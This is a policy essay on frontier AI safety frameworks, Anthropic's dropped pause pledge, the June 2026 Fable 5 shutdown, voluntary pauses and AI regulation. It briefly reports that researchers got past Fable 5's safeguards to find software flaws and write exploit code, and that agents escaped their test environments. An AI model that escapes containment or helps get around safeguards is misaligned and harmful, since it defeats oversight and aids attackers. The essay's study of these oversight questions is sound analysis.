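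The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses two capability levels in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI's ability to improve itself. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level could create new routes to severe harm, so the safeguards have to be in place during development. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

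Google DeepMind's framework adds an *alert threshold* below each critical level, meant to trip when a model might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for helping people with cyberattacks. Google judged that the model had not reached the critical level, but sped up its work on safeguards because a revised version might reach it within months. The threshold worked as a safety margin should, because it prompted Google to prepare early.

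### What the frameworks commit companies to

Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice in the group on every criterion would have scored 54%.

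| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from combining the best practices of all twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |

No company scored even 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The companies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. A measurable limit might be a one-in-10,000 chance per year of an accident that kills a thousand people. Nobody could calculate that chance precisely for a frontier model, but a stated limit would at least make any later relaxation obvious.

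The frameworks were also vague about stopping. Most companies said they "may consider" major steps such as a pause, or would take them "as appropriate", and left it unclear who had the final say. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. Most contained almost nothing about how the companies would discover kinds of risk not yet listed.

These scores measure what companies wrote down, which may be better or worse than what they do. Stelling and colleagues accept that the scoring is partly subjective, and one of them, Siméon Campos, helped write the model framework from which they took their criteria. Low marks are also natural in a field this young. But the high combined score for governance shows that companies could improve a good deal without scientific breakthroughs, since appointing a risk officer doesn't depend on better ways of testing AI. Because the frameworks are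 vague, outsiders often can't predict what a company will do after a bad test result, or tell later whether it kept its word.

### Acting on an unclear result

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not shown that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. It therefore introduced its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards as a precaution. These included classifiers for dangerous biology and chemistry, and stronger protection of the model's weights.

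Anthropic (2026) later described a "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company couldn't argue convincingly that the risk was low. The results didn't show that the risk was high either, because knowing the answers is different from making a weapon in a laboratory. The company supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished.

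Treating an unclear result as if the model had crossed the threshold was the right response, particularly as Anthropic found the added burden reasonable. OpenAI did much the same in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent with its safeguards for High biological risk. But Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act, and saying only that a model might have crossed one turned out to be a weak argument.

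The episode looks less strict because Anthropic narrowed its security standard on 14 May, about a week before the stronger safeguards took effect. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. After the change, it no longer required the company to protect the weights from sophisticated insiders at all. The company called this a minor revision. It may have been realistic, but a threshold gives less protection if a company can lower the requirement just before it applies.

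### The pause commitment that Anthropic dropped

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic also promised in its original policy to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. It removed this promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

Anthropic gave three reasons. Its thresholds had proved too ambiguous to win public support for strict measures, the US government was putting competitiveness ahead of safety, and a single company might be unable to meet the higher requirements. As an example of the last, it cited a RAND report's statement that protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

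It also argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. By the policy's own account, this situation "has not yet arisen". One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

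Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely concluded that it had broken its word. Some now think that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. In November, the organisers of a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited the change as one of their reasons. More than a thousand people signed the statement within a week.

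Holden Karnofsky, who developed the idea of such policies with METR in 2023 and now works at Anthropic, gives a partial defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). One of his original goals was to make companies work urgently on safeguards, and he thinks a standard that would be embarrassing to miss can do this without an ironclad promise. The ASL-3 safeguards are some evidence for his view, since Anthropic says it developed better classifiers to comply. But embarrassment is a weak incentive when a company can rewrite the standard, and a promise to pause matters most when pausing would set the company back.

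The old commitment might have faced its first serious test within a year. In November, Anthropic said it had reached its threshold for AI dramatically accelerating its research. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the company had activated part of its policy just before its shares went on sale. Under the new policy, crossing that threshold leads to more security research, logging and outside review, whereas the old one would have required Anthropic to pause if its safeguards weren't adequate for that level. Pausing is now left to the company's judgement, and since April the policy has stated that it remains free to do so whenever it sees fit.

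### Responses between doing nothing and switching off

Withdrawing a model is the most drastic response to a warning and is often unnecessary. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes a range of measures for when a model turns out to be dangerous after release. Most have since been used somewhere in the industry.

| Response | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Close accounts, or admit only people who pass a check | Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic offers only to verified organisations |
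| Limit how much people use the model | Cap the number or speed of requests | Throttling a suspicious account |
| Restrict abilities or features | Filter some subjects, or remove tools | Fable 5's blocks on hacking and biology |
| Restrict purposes | Forbid some uses and enforce the ban | The cybersecurity-only terms of Project Glasswing |
| Withdraw the model | Return to an earlier version, or switch the model off for everyone | The GPT-4o rollback, and Fable 5 in June 2026 |

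The milder measures are useful when a company knows who or what is causing the harm. If one group of criminals is misusing a model, the company can close their accounts without affecting other users. But when a method of getting past the safeguards is spreading online, closing accounts one by one will be too slow, and the company may have to block all requests on a subject until it has a better filter.

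Companies have good reasons to hesitate before withdrawing a model, since doing so costs money, embarrasses the company and may disable customers' products. O'Brien and colleagues therefore stress preparation. They recommend that developers keep control over access to their models, set up teams with plans for such emergencies, and write customer contracts that allow sudden restrictions. A hospital that uses an AI model, for example, should know beforehand which older model will replace it. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that none of these measures help with models whose weights have been openly released.

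### The withdrawal of Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after launching a model, Anthropic received a US government order barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The order was binding and relied on export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone.

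According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company later learned that the government was reacting to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

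Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) plays down the danger. The company found that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon researchers' method more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless programming work.

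The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for and deal with security risks, help develop standards for future models and tell the government about malicious activity. Customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July, after nearly three weeks without it. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a "fragile truce".

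If Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, the order did little to protect the public, since an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. The order also cut off the Glasswing partners who were using Mythos 5 to repair important software. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own product, but its claim is specific enough for others to check. The company reports that researchers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

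The episode showed that a company can withdraw a hosted frontier model within hours. It also showed the value of preparation, because Anthropic couldn't tell which users the restriction covered and so shut the model down for everyone.

Neither side had an agreed way to judge how serious the Amazon finding was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a method of bypassing safeguards on four points:

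1. How far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do.
2. How many kinds of attack it helps with.
3. How little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack.
4. How easily other people could find it.

If Anthropic's account is right, the Amazon method would score low on at least the first point. A scale like this could help a government reserve shutdowns for the worst cases. However, the companies drafting it also sell the models it would be used to rate.

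### The pauses of November 2026

Anthropic's next pauses were voluntary. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that the company had stopped the general release of new frontier models so that its safeguards could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

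The two measures address different dangers. The release pause keeps new abilities away from criminals until Anthropic has better filters against misuse, but employees can still use the models. The training delay postpones the abilities themselves, and it came with the 14-day wait before using new models for capabilities research.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of the delay. The estimate depends on uncertain modelling, but a small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime and its competitors haven't stopped. The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to repair a serious weakness in its security, since that benefit doesn't depend on slowing the whole field.

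No published threshold triggered either pause, so nobody could have predicted the pauses from the company's policy. The end of the release pause is equally hard to predict, because Anthropic will decide when its filters are good enough. Amodei still rejects a general halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He does want to slow down, and proposes that the law require risk assessments, testing, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on the pace of development.

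### Who can compel a developer to act

A voluntary pause requires a developer that is willing to stop. In late 2026, what happened when a developer was unwilling depended heavily on where it did business.

The European Union has the broadest powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. The code sets deadlines for a first incident report: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as stolen weights, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health.

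Developers don't need the European Commission's approval to release a model. But since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to test models itself, restrict their sale or order their withdrawal, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over agents that had escaped from their test environments.

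California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mostly on disclosure and gives nobody the power to stop a release. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework that also covers internal use, and a report on each new model. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, and alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. This gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague, since a vague framework is harder to violate.

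New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but stricter about incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours. It also sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The bill the legislature first passed would have banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated the removal of that ban before signing.

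The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is voluntary. Amodei says it advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three more forceful proposals before Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for unintentional harm their models do to others.

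| Rule | What developers must report or provide | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Framework, model reports, serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | The European Commission, by restricting or withdrawing a model |
| California's SB 53 | Framework, model reports, critical incidents within 15 days | Nobody, though the state can seek fines |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety protocols, incidents within 72 hours | Nobody, though the state can seek fines |
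| US export controls | Whatever a licence requires | The Commerce Department, where foreigners would have access |
| White House accord | Nothing by law | Nobody |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals | Models for government evaluation | A new federal regulator, if one of them passes |

So far, the federal government has stopped a released frontier model only by using export controls, which were written for other purposes. They work quickly but are badly suited to this use. They formally cover only foreigners, although an American criminal could do just as much damage, and in June they let officials act without explaining their evidence to the company. The proposals in Congress would at least create a dedicated regulator. According to Transformer, the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections made strong legislation much more likely, although it would still need President Trump's signature.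 Even if the SAFE AI Act became law, most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

### Competition

An example with made-up numbers shows why Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally is partly right. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. If one developer halves its own risk, the total falls to 8.7%. If all five do so, it falls to 4.9%. One company acting alone therefore achieves about a fifth of the reduction the whole industry could. This is a good reason to want rules for everyone, but one company's precautions are still worthwhile in the meantime.

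Caution makes things worse only if it increases somebody else's risk by more than it reduces the company's own. In the example, the careful developer's caution would have to push a rival's risk from 2% to above 3%, perhaps because the rival wins the careful developer's customers and spends the money on faster development. This could happen, but a company that uses the argument to justify dropping a safeguard should have evidence that it is happening.

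Other frameworks make similar allowances. OpenAI's lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, as long as it says so publicly and the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Stelling and colleagues warn that if several companies measure their risk against one another's, their standards could sink together, because each step down would look harmless compared with the last. Anthropic's policy also includes commitments that apply when the company is confident that other developers are taking the same precautions. This is a better use of comparisons because it rewards a company for getting its rivals to take precautions too.

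### Conflicts of interest and regulatory capture

A company that decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold has a large financial stake in the answer. Anthropic has tried to reduce this conflict of interest. Its policy now requires outside review of its risk reports in some circumstances, and since April its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, can request a review and must approve the choice of reviewers. These are improvements, though the company still writes the argument that the reviewers examine. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also includes Claude's own review of the assessment of whether its models might be misaligned. This review might catch mistakes in the reasoning, but it is poor evidence of safety if the model's honesty is in doubt.

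Even when a government makes the decision, companies can still gain too much influence over their regulator. In the June settlement, Anthropic promised computing power for government testing and research, and technical staff to work alongside the evaluators. The government probably needs this help, since few people outside the companies understand the models well. But officials who depend on a company's computers and staff may find it harder to block that company's next product. They would be more independent with their own budget for testing.

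Large companies can also shape rules that their smaller competitors can't afford to follow. California limits this danger by applying its main duties only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic's policy likewise recommends sparing small developers unnecessary paperwork.

The opposite danger is that a government will use these powers to punish companies it dislikes, as the Cato Institute fears. A regulator that can stop a release should have to show the company its evidence, at least confidentially, and let the company challenge it quickly. That rule might have shortened the June shutdown, because Anthropic could have started by testing the Amazon researchers' method on other models.

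### Making society harder to harm

All these powers are meant to control AI models or the companies that build them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan put more weight on preparing the rest of society. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks and urge institutions to reform.

They hold this position even though they expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they think people and organisations will set the pace of its effects, as Narayanan and Kapoor did in *AI as Normal Technology*. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

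Resilience has a large advantage over thresholds and pauses because it works whichever model an attacker uses. A hospital that has repaired its software is safer from Fable, from an open-weights model that nobody can recall, and from a criminal without AI. Resilience also doesn't require anyone to decide whether a model has crossed an ambiguous line. The backlog of unrepaired flaws from Project Glasswing shows that open-source projects badly need more repair work. Paying more people to fix software would probably have protected the public more than finding another thousand flaws.

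The case for putting resilience first is much weaker for biological weapons. Better ventilation, faster vaccine production and checks on orders for synthetic DNA would help, but they take years to build, and a pandemic could kill a great many people even in a well-prepared country. Until such defences exist, keeping dangerous abilities out of public models is one of the few protections a company can put in place within weeks.

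Resilience also depends on some of the measures it might seem to replace. Defenders need testing and monitoring to learn what the next models can do, and they need time to respond. Since a serious flaw in Glasswing took about two weeks to repair, a release pause of a few months could give maintainers time for many repairs, if someone pays for the work, while a delay of two or three days would allow very few.
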